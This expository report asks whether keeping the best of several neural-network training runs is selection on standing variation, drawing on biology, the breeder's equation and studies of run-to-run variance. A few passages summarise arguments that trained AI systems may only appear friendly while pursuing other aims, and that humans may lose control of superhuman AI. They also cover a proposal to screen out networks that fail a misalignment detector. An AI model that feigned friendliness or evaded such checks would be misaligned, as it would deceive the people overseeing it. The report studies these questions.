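# Whether choosing the best of several training runs is selection on standing variation

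## What is being claimed, and what is a training run?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and chance affects the result, so a developer who runs the same training procedure twice gets two different networks. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in Pythia, a suite of small language models. They trained five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each. With the originals, that made fifty networks, ten of each size. The ten largest share their design and data. According to *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), two of these ten had sudden jumps in error during training and are outliers in performance.

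Van der Wal and colleagues released all their new networks because they wanted to study the differences between them. Suppose a developer needs only one network. She trains ten, tests them, keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes the rest. Researchers do this in practice. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026), a paper on reasoning from several pieces of evidence, trained seven networks for each subject area and used the most accurate one in all later experiments. For compliance, the chosen network's accuracy was 86.0%, compared with an average of 85.6% for the seven.

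Some people see choosing the best of several training runs as a kind of evolution, with the developer acting as the environment. Others answer that a choice among ten candidates is far too small to matter compared with the training that produced them.

### Recipe, seed and run

In this report, a *recipe* is the data, architecture, objective and settings of a training procedure, which is everything except its random choices. A *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices. A *run* is one complete execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one trained network. *Best-of-N selection* means training N networks and keeping the one that scores highest on some test. In the clearest cases, this is a *held-out test*, whose results don't affect the training updates.

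Those updates come from gradient descent. The computer runs the network on a small batch of examples and measures the error. It then works out, for all the weights at once, how slightly increasing each one would change the error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*), where *η* is a small number that sets the step size. If a weight is 0.50, the slope is +2 and *η* is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer repeats these steps with further batches, often many thousands of times.

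None of this is random in itself, but Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the ways chance enters training. The program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. It may also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping an image left to right, and it may randomly switch off parts of the network during training, a technique called dropout. Finally, the low-level software that does the arithmetic on graphics chips can give very slightly different answers to the same sum. No seed controls this last source, so a developer has to turn it off to get the same network from the same seed. Doing so reduced speed by around 15% in the software they tested.

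The starting weights matter about as much as any other source of randomness. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 small image classifiers for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed, and found nearly the same spread of results every time. To see why, they trained two classifiers identically except for one weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer can represent, around the tenth decimal place. After three passes through the data, one classifier was right 41.27% of the time and the other 30.85%. By the end of training, their accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, though their weights differed. Training amplifies even the smallest disturbance, so it makes little difference where the disturbance came from.

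Language models show the same pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied only the starting weights and the data order. Across five runs, the standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the figures are consistent with either source alone producing most of the spread.

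It is less clear when in training this happens. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, slightly changed one copy and trained both with exactly the same random choices. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the two copies to different solutions, but later a change that small no longer did. Summers and Dinneen had found a much longer window, because the spread in accuracy stayed nearly as high when they held back all randomness for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data. The results may differ because Kwok and colleagues made only one change, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue after the first 50 passes. Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks are far more stable than networks that start from random weights. A developer who picks among several fine-tuned copies of one model may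 therefore have less variety to pick from than one who trains each candidate from scratch.

### Selection, standing variation and bits

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ. Some differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves, and some of those are *heritable*, meaning that parents pass them on. Heritable differences that lead to more offspring become more common over generations.

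Biologists distinguish two sources for such differences. Suppose that five beetles in every hundred already carry a gene that protects them from a pesticide. A farmer sprays the field, the other ninety-five die, and the next generation descends from the survivors. Selection here acted on *standing variation*, heritable differences already present in the population when selection began. If no beetle had carried the gene, resistance could have evolved only after a new mutation, a copying error in some beetle's DNA. Selection on standing variation can start at once, but the spray only makes an existing gene more common and doesn't create new ones.

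The natural unit for the amount of selection is the *bit of selection*, which is one halving of the set of possible outcomes. A breeder who keeps one puppy from a litter of eight has halved the litter three times, and so has applied three bits. In general, keeping the top 1 in 2^b applies b bits. The developer with ten networks applies log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the researchers with seven applied about 2.8. Bits measure only how far a choice narrows the set of outcomes, so picking the calmest of eight puppies and picking the one with the whitest paws both apply three bits.

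When the idea is applied to machine learning, the finished networks are the population, and gradient descent corresponds to each animal's growth from egg to adult. The networks differ before anyone tests them, so choosing among them looks like selection on standing variation. Whether the analogy holds depends mostly on whether a later network inherits anything from the chosen one.

### The two arguments

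Neither side of this dispute seems to have a standard statement of its argument, so both arguments below are pieced together from points made by different people. The case for an evolutionary loop comes first.

1. Runs of one recipe with different seeds end in networks that behave differently.
2. Developers train several such networks, test them and keep the one that does best.
3. The differences exist before the developers choose, so the choice is selection on standing variation.
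4. Developers copy the winner and build later systems on it, so its traits spread while those of the losers disappear.
5. Around gradient descent, therefore, there is an outer loop that works as evolution works, and it pushes networks towards whatever scores well on the tests.

The first step is well supported. Besides the experiments above, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a case in which the seed did not affect accuracy on familiar kinds of data but did change how the networks handled unfamiliar kinds. The second step describes a real practice, though it is unclear how common it is for the largest models. The fourth is the most doubtful, because a developer who discards nine networks, ships the tenth and starts again from random weights the next year has passed on nothing through the weights.

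The word "outer" can be confusing here because *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* uses it for a different layer. In its example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the "inner" algorithm is the trained player, and the "outer" algorithm is the learning procedure that edits the player, probably by gradient descent. For brains, the outer algorithm is evolution. The loop in the argument above is a further layer, outside gradient descent, that only accepts or rejects finished players without editing them.

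The reply starts from the size of the choice.

1. Picking one network out of N supplies at most log2 N bits of selection.
2. N stays small, because every extra candidate costs a complete run. Even a thousand runs would give only about 10 bits, and a million only about 20.
3. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at every update and so supplies vastly more information to each network than the choice among networks does.
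4. The outer loop's share in making the network what it is, therefore, is negligible.

The two conclusions are compatible as stated, because a process can have the form of evolution and contribute almost nothing. The two sides would disagree over whether the loop matters, and there the reply also has a gap, since a contribution of a few bits isn't necessarily negligible. If gradient descent leaves some important trait undetermined, a single bit might determine it.

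### Why it matters

People who study the risks of AI have argued for years about whether evolution is a good guide to what training will produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it is in one central respect. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the thesis of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*. Natural selection shaped humans only for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception and use it gladly. By the same reasoning, a system that gradient descent has shaped to be helpful may end up wanting something else that only accompanied helpfulness during training.

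Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish natural selection from gradient descent. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to the book, they write that natural selection could learn only a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent calculates an adjustment for each of billions or trillions of weights on every batch. The case against the outer loop also rests on this contrast, but they draw a more pessimistic conclusion from it. They suggest that because the genome had so little room, evolution made some people genuinely friendly, which was a simple way to get creatures that look friendly. Gradient descent has room for far more elaborate ways of looking friendly and is under less pressure to produce genuine friendliness.

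Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that outpaces the methods for keeping it safe.) He points out that evolution acts on genes, and that nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. He estimates that a human brain makes roughly 1.2 billion learning updates in twenty years, after which evolution takes one small step. Training a network is much more like learning within a lifetime than like the step between lifetimes. Pope treats ancient and modern humans as separate training runs in different surroundings, so he thinks their different behavior is no evidence about what one trained system will do when its surroundings change.

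A contributor to the forum LessWrong has proposed a third comparison, between training and selective breeding. Developers choose the data and decide what to reward, much as breeders control their animals' surroundings and decide which ones reproduce. Dogs, which were bred this way, are fairly friendly towards people. The contributor acknowledges that breeders must wait for a useful variant to arise by chance, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, and counts this difference in favour of training. Critics reply that breeders also get many traits they were not looking for. Pug breeders, for example, wanted flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. The critics add that such surprises can occur along many more dimensions in an AI system than in a dog.

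Best-of-N selection doesn't fit neatly into any of the three positions. Pope's case depends on the claim that nobody trains AI systems with an outer process that starts each learner from scratch, lets it take billions of steps, takes one step itself and then discards the learner. A developer who trains ten networks and deletes nine is doing something similar on a tiny scale. Pope would presumably reply that the scale matters, since he argues that a developer with a given budget does best to spend it on one large run. The breeding comparison rests mainly on the choice of data and rewards, which belongs to the recipe, but the most literal counterpart to a breeder picking from a litter is a developer picking among runs.

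The question also matters in practice to developers who have a test for misalignment, that is, for aims in the system that differ from the ones they intended. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* concludes that training a network to pass the test is doomed, but that discarding networks that fail and training new ones is a good idea. The proposal changes the training recipe between attempts, not only the seed, but it still relies on choosing among finished networks. If that kind of choice is too weak to do harm, it might also be too weak to screen out misaligned networks.

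Choosing among training runs matters to the dispute about evolution because a developer selects finished networks only by their outward behaviour, as natural selection does with animals. The developer therefore also picks up any hidden trait that tends to accompany a high score. If this selection among runs is real and strong enough to matter, part of the comparison with natural selection still holds, even for someone who accepts everything Pope says about gradient descent. If it is negligible, the comparison has to rest on the similarity between natural selection and gradient descent themselves, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mainly rely on.

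## Does picking a run count as selection on standing variation?

The usual test for whether something evolves by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls his summary perhaps the most commonly cited one of the theory.

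1. *Variation.* The individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. *Differential fitness.* Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. *Heredity.* Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

A population will change for as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin's 1985 version, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, has a heredity condition that requires only that offspring resemble their parents. He describes the three conditions there as both necessary and sufficient.

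Lewontin's conditions can apply to more than animals and plants. He left the mechanism of inheritance open, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. He also didn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Neural networks could therefore qualify, so it is reasonable to check whether the conditions hold when a developer trains ten networks, keeps the best and deletes the other nine.

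Her ten networks vary in behavior because they were trained with different seeds. They also differ in survival, since only one of the ten files remains. Whether they differ in reproduction is less clear. A network that sits on a disk has survived but has no offspring. If the developer installs the winner on a thousand servers, it has a thousand copies and the losers have none, so on a generous reading the condition of differential fitness is fully met.

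The case for counting the choice of a run as selection is weakest on heredity. A single choice among ten finished networks involves no second generation, so there are no parents and offspring to compare. Lewontin discusses a similar case, reporting an account of the origin of life in which lightning and radiation produced a variety of complex molecules in the early oceans, but no existing molecule served as a template for a new one. He concludes that natural selection among these molecules was impossible without reproduction or heredity.

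Molecules that do serve as templates can evolve even in a test tube. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues added a single molecule of RNA to a mixture of RNA's building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced variants, and the variants that copied faster became more common. When the mixture contained a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, one resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Ten networks trained from ten seeds are more like the molecules in the early oceans, because one process produced them all and none was a template for another.

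### What existing variation can and can't do

Evolution from standing variation is fast, and existing differences limit what it can achieve. Choosing among runs seems to share both features. Barrett and Schluter (2008), in *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*, review the evidence for them in evolution. They define standing genetic variation as the presence of more than one version of a gene in a population. Selection can act immediately on a useful version that is already there. That version also usually starts from many copies, so it is less likely to disappear by chance than a useful new mutation, which starts from one.

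The threespine stickleback is a clear example of selection on standing variation. In the sea, this small fish has 32 to 36 bony plates along its sides. After the last Ice Age, sticklebacks colonised freshwater lakes, and the lake populations now have zero to nine. The same gene accounts for the loss of armour in every freshwater population that researchers sampled. The lakes are only about 10,000 years old, but the low-armour version of the gene is more than two million years old, and a few sticklebacks in the sea still carry it. The lake populations didn't need a new mutation to lose their armour, because colonists from the sea brought the low-armour version with them.

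Barrett and Schluter think that standing variation surely could not sustain large-scale evolution over long periods without a steady supply of new mutations. Even short-term adaptation sometimes needs new mutations. Europeans who can digest milk as adults probably owe this to a gene variant that came from the Middle East with cattle farming, but three other variants with the same effect probably arose as new mutations in sub-Saharan Africa.

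Best-of-N selection is fast in the same way, since the developer can choose as soon as the test results are in. It also has the same limit, because she can't get a better network than the best of her ten, however carefully she tests them.

However, the stickleback gene also had a long history. Barrett and Schluter note that standing variants may already have been through selection, in past environments or elsewhere in a species' range, which makes those with large effects more likely to be useful. Gradient descent has similarly given all ten finished networks a low error on the training data, but it has not selected among behaviours that the training objective leaves open. If one of the networks handles unfamiliar data in an odd way, no earlier selection has tested whether that behaviour is useful.

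### The breeder's equation

Breeders have a simple formula for how much of a choice carries over to the next generation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, *S*, is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus that of the whole population they came from. The response, *R*, is the average of the offspring minus that same population average. The *heritability*, *h²*, is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. It lies between 0 and 1, and the 2 is part of the symbol, so no squaring is needed.

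The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen's 1903 study of heredity in beans provides an example. Botany online's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations* reprints his counts for a variety of brown beans that contains many separate lines. Parent beans in weight class 30 had offspring that averaged 44.5, and parents in class 60 had offspring that averaged 51.9. The parents differed by 30 and the offspring by 7.4, so roughly a quarter of the difference carried over, and *h²* was about 0.25.

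If a grower's beans average 45 and she plants only large ones averaging 65, then *S* is 20, *R* is 0.25 × 20 = 5, and her next crop should average about 50. The other 15 units of the parents' advantage disappear because they came from things the beans could not pass on, such as where the pod sat on the plant and how much nourishment reached each bean.

### If the developer copies the recipe

The equation applies to training runs once we specify what the next generation is. In the first case, a developer chooses her best network, uses it for a year, and then trains a replacement from random weights with the same recipe and a new seed.

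A run scores *m* + *e*, where *m* is the recipe's average score and *e* is the amount that luck adds or subtracts. The developer picks the run with the largest *e*. If she then trains a replacement with the same recipe, it scores *m* + *e′*, where *e′* is independent of *e* and averages zero. The replacement's expected score is therefore *m*, the same as if she had picked the worst run or none at all. Heritability (*h²*) is zero, so the response to selection (*R*) is zero however large the selection differential (*S*) was.

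In the paper on reasoning from several pieces of evidence, the chosen network beat the candidates' average on compliance by 0.4 percentage points, which is *S*. A new network trained with the same recipe should on average have none of that advantage.

Johannsen ran essentially this experiment on beans. He worked with *pure lines*, each descended from a single self-fertilised plant. The beans within a line had the same heredity but still differed in weight. For several generations he planted the lightest and heaviest beans from such lines, and Botany online reports that the average weight did not change. The weight of the offspring depended on the line, and according to the biography *Wilhelm Ludvig Johannsen (1857–1927)*, a bean from a heavy line could be below average without this affecting the weight of its offspring. Johannsen concluded that selection could only sort between types already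 present in a mixed population.

This also explains why selection worked on the variety as a whole. A heavy bean from a mixture of lines is more likely to belong to a heavy line, so a grower who plants heavy beans ends up with more of the heavy lines. Within one line, the heavy and light beans have the same heredity, so planting the heavy ones doesn't make the next crop heavier. The general lesson, as plant breeders now put it, is that selection can remove variation but can't create it, so *Digitalizing breeding in plants*, a review of modern breeding methods, describes selection within a pure line as meaningless.

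In 1909 Johannsen introduced the words *genotype*, for an organism's hereditary disposition, and *phenotype*, for its observable characteristics. For a developer who retrains from scratch, the recipe corresponds to the genotype and the finished network to the phenotype. The random seed corresponds to the accidents of growth, such as a pod's position on the plant. Peirson explains in *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction* that Johannsen argued against the idea that parents transmit their own characteristics to their offspring. He thought a mother and her offspring are alike because the same hereditary disposition shaped both. Likewise, this year's network may closely resemble last year's, but only because the same recipe produced both.

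The parallel depends on the recipe staying the same. Many developers vary the recipe between candidates, for instance by trying different step sizes or data mixtures, which puts them in the position of a grower with a mixed variety. The winner may have had a better recipe, better luck or both. Suppose that differences between recipes account for three quarters of the variance in the scores and luck for the rest. If the winner beat the average by 2 points and the developer reuses its recipe with a new seed, she should expect to keep about 1.5 of them and lose the rest, which came from the old seed. She is selecting on heritable differences between recipes.

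If she also reuses the seed, changes nothing else, and turns off the small inconsistencies in the graphics chips, she will get the same network again, which she could get with less computation by copying it. But if she improves the recipe, there is little reason to expect the same seed to be lucky again, because training amplifies even the tiny disturbance that Summers and Dinneen tried, and new data or a new architecture is a far larger one.

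### If the developer copies the weights

The answer is different for a developer who keeps the winner's weights and builds her next system from them. A copy of those weights is the same function as the original, so it has all the same abilities and faults.

Gardeners do something similar when they grow a plant from a cutting. An apple tree raised from seed gets only half its genes from the tree that bore the apple, so a good combination of genes can easily break up. A cutting keeps the whole combination. Copying weights preserves even more, because a network's weights also contain all the effects of chance during training, while a cutting from a tree that did well in rich soil doesn't bring the soil with it. In Johannsen's terms, the phenotype itself has become heritable, which he denied for beans.

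In the breeder's equation, *h²* is therefore 1 for the network's real abilities, at least until the developer trains the copy further. It is usually lower for the network's test score, because the winner may also have been lucky in which questions came up, and that luck does not carry over to a new test. The heritability of the score then equals the test's *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the runs.

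A copy of a network includes all its traits, even those nobody chose. Barrett and Schluter describe a related effect in genetics called *hitchhiking*, in which a neutral gene version becomes common because it sits near a useful one on the same chromosome. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, which gradually separates the two over generations. Plain copying doesn't reshuffle anything, so a quirk that the highest-scoring network happened to have stays in its copies. In this case, the evolutionary argument is right that the winner's traits spread while the losers' traits disappear.

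### Draws from a recipe are not a population

Even when the developer copies the weights, her ten candidates differ from a biological population in another way. In the pesticide example, the spray raised the share of resistant beetles from 5% to 100%, which changed the stock that all future beetles come from.

Deleting nine networks doesn't change the odds for future runs, because the recipe fixes a distribution of possible networks and each run is an independent draw from it. If one run in twenty has a certain trait, the developer could select for that trait a hundred times, and one new run in twenty would still have it. For the same reason, she can't use up the variation, whereas spraying can no longer select for resistance once all the beetles are resistant. If she dislikes all ten of her networks, she can train ten more that will vary just as much.

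This makes the word "standing" less meaningful than it first seems. One developer might train ten networks together and then pick the best, while another trains ten one at a time and always keeps the better of the latest network and the previous best. The first chooses among existing differences. The second gets most of her candidates after selection has begun, which looks more like waiting for mutations. Yet both end up with the best of ten independent draws, so their prospects are equally good.

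In biology, the distinction between standing variation and new mutations matters because a population may wait a long time for a useful mutation and then lose it by chance. A developer, however, can order another run whenever she can pay for it and is unlikely to lose a good network.

### One round of breeding, or sorting without descent?

The best defense of the evolutionary label is to compare the developer with a plant breeder. A breeder who raises a hundred seedlings, keeps the best one and grows cuttings from it is practicing artificial selection on differences that already existed. It is still selection if she does it only once, or if it doesn't change the next generation. The breeder's equation has separate symbols for the selection and its effect, and it would be odd to deny that Johannsen was selecting beans because their offspring's average weight stayed the same.

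The immune system may offer an even closer match. In Macfarlane Burnet's theory, the body already contains perhaps 10,000 types of cell, each of which makes a different antibody. A foreign substance reacts with the type that fits it, and cells of that type multiply. Lewontin treats this as selection among cells. A developer does much the same when she trains several networks, finds the one that suits her purpose and runs thousands of copies of it.

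A critic could object that the developer is only sorting, as a sieve separates large pebbles from small ones without the pebbles evolving. Philosophers of biology call the thing selection acts on directly an *interactor*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines this as something that meets its environment as a whole, in a way that affects what gets copied. A finished network is tested as a whole. But if the developer later discards it and starts again from random weights, the test hasn't affected what gets copied.

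The critic is pointing to a substantive difference, which is that choices among fresh runs don't build on each other. Natural selection can produce something as complicated as an eye because each generation builds on the previous one. But training ten runs this year and ten next year, then keeping the best, is the same as choosing the best of twenty runs at once.

The critic is right about retraining. Standing variation has to be heritable, and differences between seeds are not heritable when the developer copies only the recipe. The third step of the evolutionary argument, that the choice is selection on standing variation, relies only on the differences existing beforehand, so it also needs the fourth step, that later systems build on the winner. When developers do copy the weights, the choice can fairly be called selection on standing variation for that one round, and the objection about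 descent no longer applies.

Choosing a run has consequences even if no later model descends from it. Everyone who uses the chosen network deals with its strengths and faults for as long as it is in service. Heredity affects only what comes afterwards, and the same company may pass traits on at some times and not at others. If it builds a series of products on one set of weights, they all inherit the traits the original run acquired by chance. When it trains the next model from random weights, those traits are lost unless it passes them on some other way, such as by training the new model on the old one's answers.

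## How much do runs of the same recipe differ?

A developer's ten test scores differ partly because the networks themselves differ and partly because of luck in which questions came up. Selection can act only on the differences between the networks, and the size of those differences depends mostly on which trait she measures.

### Accuracy on familiar data

The largest experiment on this question used small image classifiers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. At the full length of 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Some runs scored above 95%, making over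 10% fewer errors than average, so a developer might well think it worth training many networks to find one of these.

To check whether the high-scoring networks were better, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images each. A better network should do well on both. But the best network on the first half was not above average on the second, and the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

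The reason is that a fully trained network's errors are almost independent of each other. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the networks recognised one particular image and 60.7% recognised another. If these successes are unrelated, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks should recognise both, and 21.83% did. A network's score therefore behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 coin flips, where each image has its own biased coin. If a fraction *ε*ᵢ of the runs get image *i* wrong and the test has *n* images, luck alone gives the scores a variance of

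(1/*n*²) × Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)

For these networks, that comes to a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed standard deviation was 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences in quality. Since variances add, the true standard deviation is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points, close to Jordan's estimate of 0.033. The test's reliability, meaning the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences, is therefore only about 5%.

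Jordan applied the same method to other networks, and in some cases most of the spread in scores came from real differences between runs. Each reliability in this table is the true variance divided by the variance of the scores.

| Networks | Standard deviation of test scores (points) | Estimated true standard deviation (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
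| CIFAR-10 classifiers, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

BERT is a language model from 2018 that comes in two sizes, Base and Large. Jordan fine-tuned each of them 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With BERT-Base, the top 15% of runs on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another set. With BERT-Large, accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs, and most of the difference remained on new questions. Dodge and colleagues had earlier reported large gains from fine-tuning BERT-Large many times and keeping the best result. Jordan's figures support doing this with BERT-Large, but a developer who did it with BERT-Base would mostly be choosing networks that suited her test.

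BERT-Large varies so much because its fine-tuning is unstable. Other researchers have suggested ways to make it more stable, such as training for longer with smaller steps. So selection was useful here partly because the recipe was faulty. The same may be true of other recipes. When Jordan trained the CIFAR-10 networks with double the best step size, the true variance rose about fivefold and average accuracy fell. He conjectures that the best step size is the largest one that doesn't cause significant true variance. If he is right, a developer who tunes her recipe well also removes much of the variation in accuracy that she could have selected from.

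Small language models trained from scratch show a similar pattern. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was close across the ten runs of each size, apart from two unstable runs of the largest model. Statistics of the weights in those two runs became unusual long before their scores dropped. However, Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so a developer would have saved little computation by using these predictions to abandon bad runs.

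Networks with nearly equal scores can answer many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two networks agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. If two networks would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5%. Whichever of these runs a developer picks, she gets about the same number of right answers, but on a different set of questions.

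### Behaviour on unfamiliar data

Accuracy varies much more between runs when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. On the ordinary test images, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects, it was 0.257 points, more than fifty times the variance. Jordan reported this as a second exception to his main result and did not know the cause.

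*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of why runs differ. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. The training objective doesn't determine which of these networks the developer gets, so that depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

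D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic. In its early stages, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the number of people an infected person infects each day and *D* is how many days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine the growth rate but not *β* and *D* separately. A rate of 0.1 per day fits equally well whether each patient infects 1.1 people a day for one day or 0.2 people a day for ten days. In the standard model of an epidemic, though, the one-day disease peaks with about 0.4% of the population infected at once, and the ten-day disease peaks with about 15%. When they fitted such a model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*.

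In this report, an *underspecified trait* is a behaviour that the training objective does not determine, so equally well-trained runs can differ in it. For example, when a forecasting program is trained only on early data, its prediction of the size of the coming peak is an underspecified trait.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found some very large differences of this kind. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer changed. On ordinary test questions, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

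McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, which is designed to detect networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. This works on most of the training data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On questions that swap subject and object like this, the runs scored from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. That range is far too wide to come from luck with the questions.

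The runs hardly differed when the first sentence was passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers". None got more than 4% of the misleading questions right. Keeping the best of the 100 networks would have helped a lot with swapped subjects and objects but hardly at all with passives.

The variation seems to come from networks settling on different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who tested whether one network's weights could be gradually changed into another's without the error rising. This was possible when both networks used grammar or both used the shortcut, but a region of higher error separated the two groups. A run therefore tends to end up in one group or the other, and further training with small steps is unlikely to move it across.

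D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in several other kinds of network. They trained 50 image classifiers with different seeds. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was 0.11 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 0.3 on brightened versions of them, and 2.4 on coarsely pixelated versions. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on altered ones.

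They also checked whether luck on the test questions could explain the spread. It could on ordinary photographs, which agrees with Jordan's later result, but not on ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Some networks were consistently but modestly better than others on ObjectNet.

The same researchers studied whether language models relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. They pretrained BERT-Large five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model twenty times. For each of the 100 resulting networks, they measured the correlation between its gender associations for each job and the actual share of women in that job. On a task of judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance varied little. Networks with strong stereotypes were barely better at the task than networks with weak ones.

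Part of this variation came from pretraining. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, fine-tuned networks that shared a pretraining run tended to show stereotypes of similar strength. Chance differences between pretraining runs therefore persisted through later training on a different task, which is the kind of heredity that selection requires.

Some of the apparent variation in bias may still come from the tests. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large differences in gender bias between runs, but attributed them to small, poorly made tests rather than to real differences between the networks. The result from D'Amour and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because networks from the same pretraining run clustered together, and random test errors would not produce such clusters.

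### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a network tries things out and receives a reward for good results. Chance also affects what the network tries, and therefore what it learns next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used the same recipe ten times to train a simulated robot, the HalfCheetah, to run. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a reader might have taken them for two different methods, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. That figure somewhat overstates the certainty if the test treated points along the same learning curve as independent, but the experiment still shows that an average of five runs could mislead. Henderson and colleagues also noted that researchers in the field often reported only the best few of their runs,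 which is a form of best-of-N selection.

When language models learn through reinforcement learning to reason about mathematics and programming problems, their average accuracy seems fairly stable from run to run. Several recent papers report repeated runs of GRPO, a popular method in which the model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat its average. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three runs of GRPO on six mathematics tests had a standard deviation of 0.46 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.44 for one with 7 billion. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs averaged 50.22%, 50.16% and 49.50% on a similar set of tests. On a single test, the 2024 AIME competition, the runs ranged from 24.17% to 26.46%. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but none of these looks like the failed runs of BERT-Large.

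The results are similar for programming. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. The rates of particular kinds of failure, such as programs exceeding their time or memory limits, varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points in the paper's examples. Two networks that solve equally many problems can therefore write programs with noticeably different faults.

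Which run is best can also depend on how the developer measures success. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs solved between 7.6% and 8.7% of AIME problems with one attempt at each, and between 43.3% and 47.8% with 256 attempts. The run that did worst with one attempt did best with 256. These differences are small enough to be luck, so there may be no real trade-off, but a developer's choice of run would still have depended on which score she used.

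Fine-tuning on worked examples can be less stable than this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using the same recipe with three seeds. Two runs scored near 76%, while the third scored 68.7% and was worse at logic and following instructions. That gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested. All three models still reasoned in Greek every time, at similar length. The paper suggests that about one run in three fails this way, although three runs are far too few to establish a rate.

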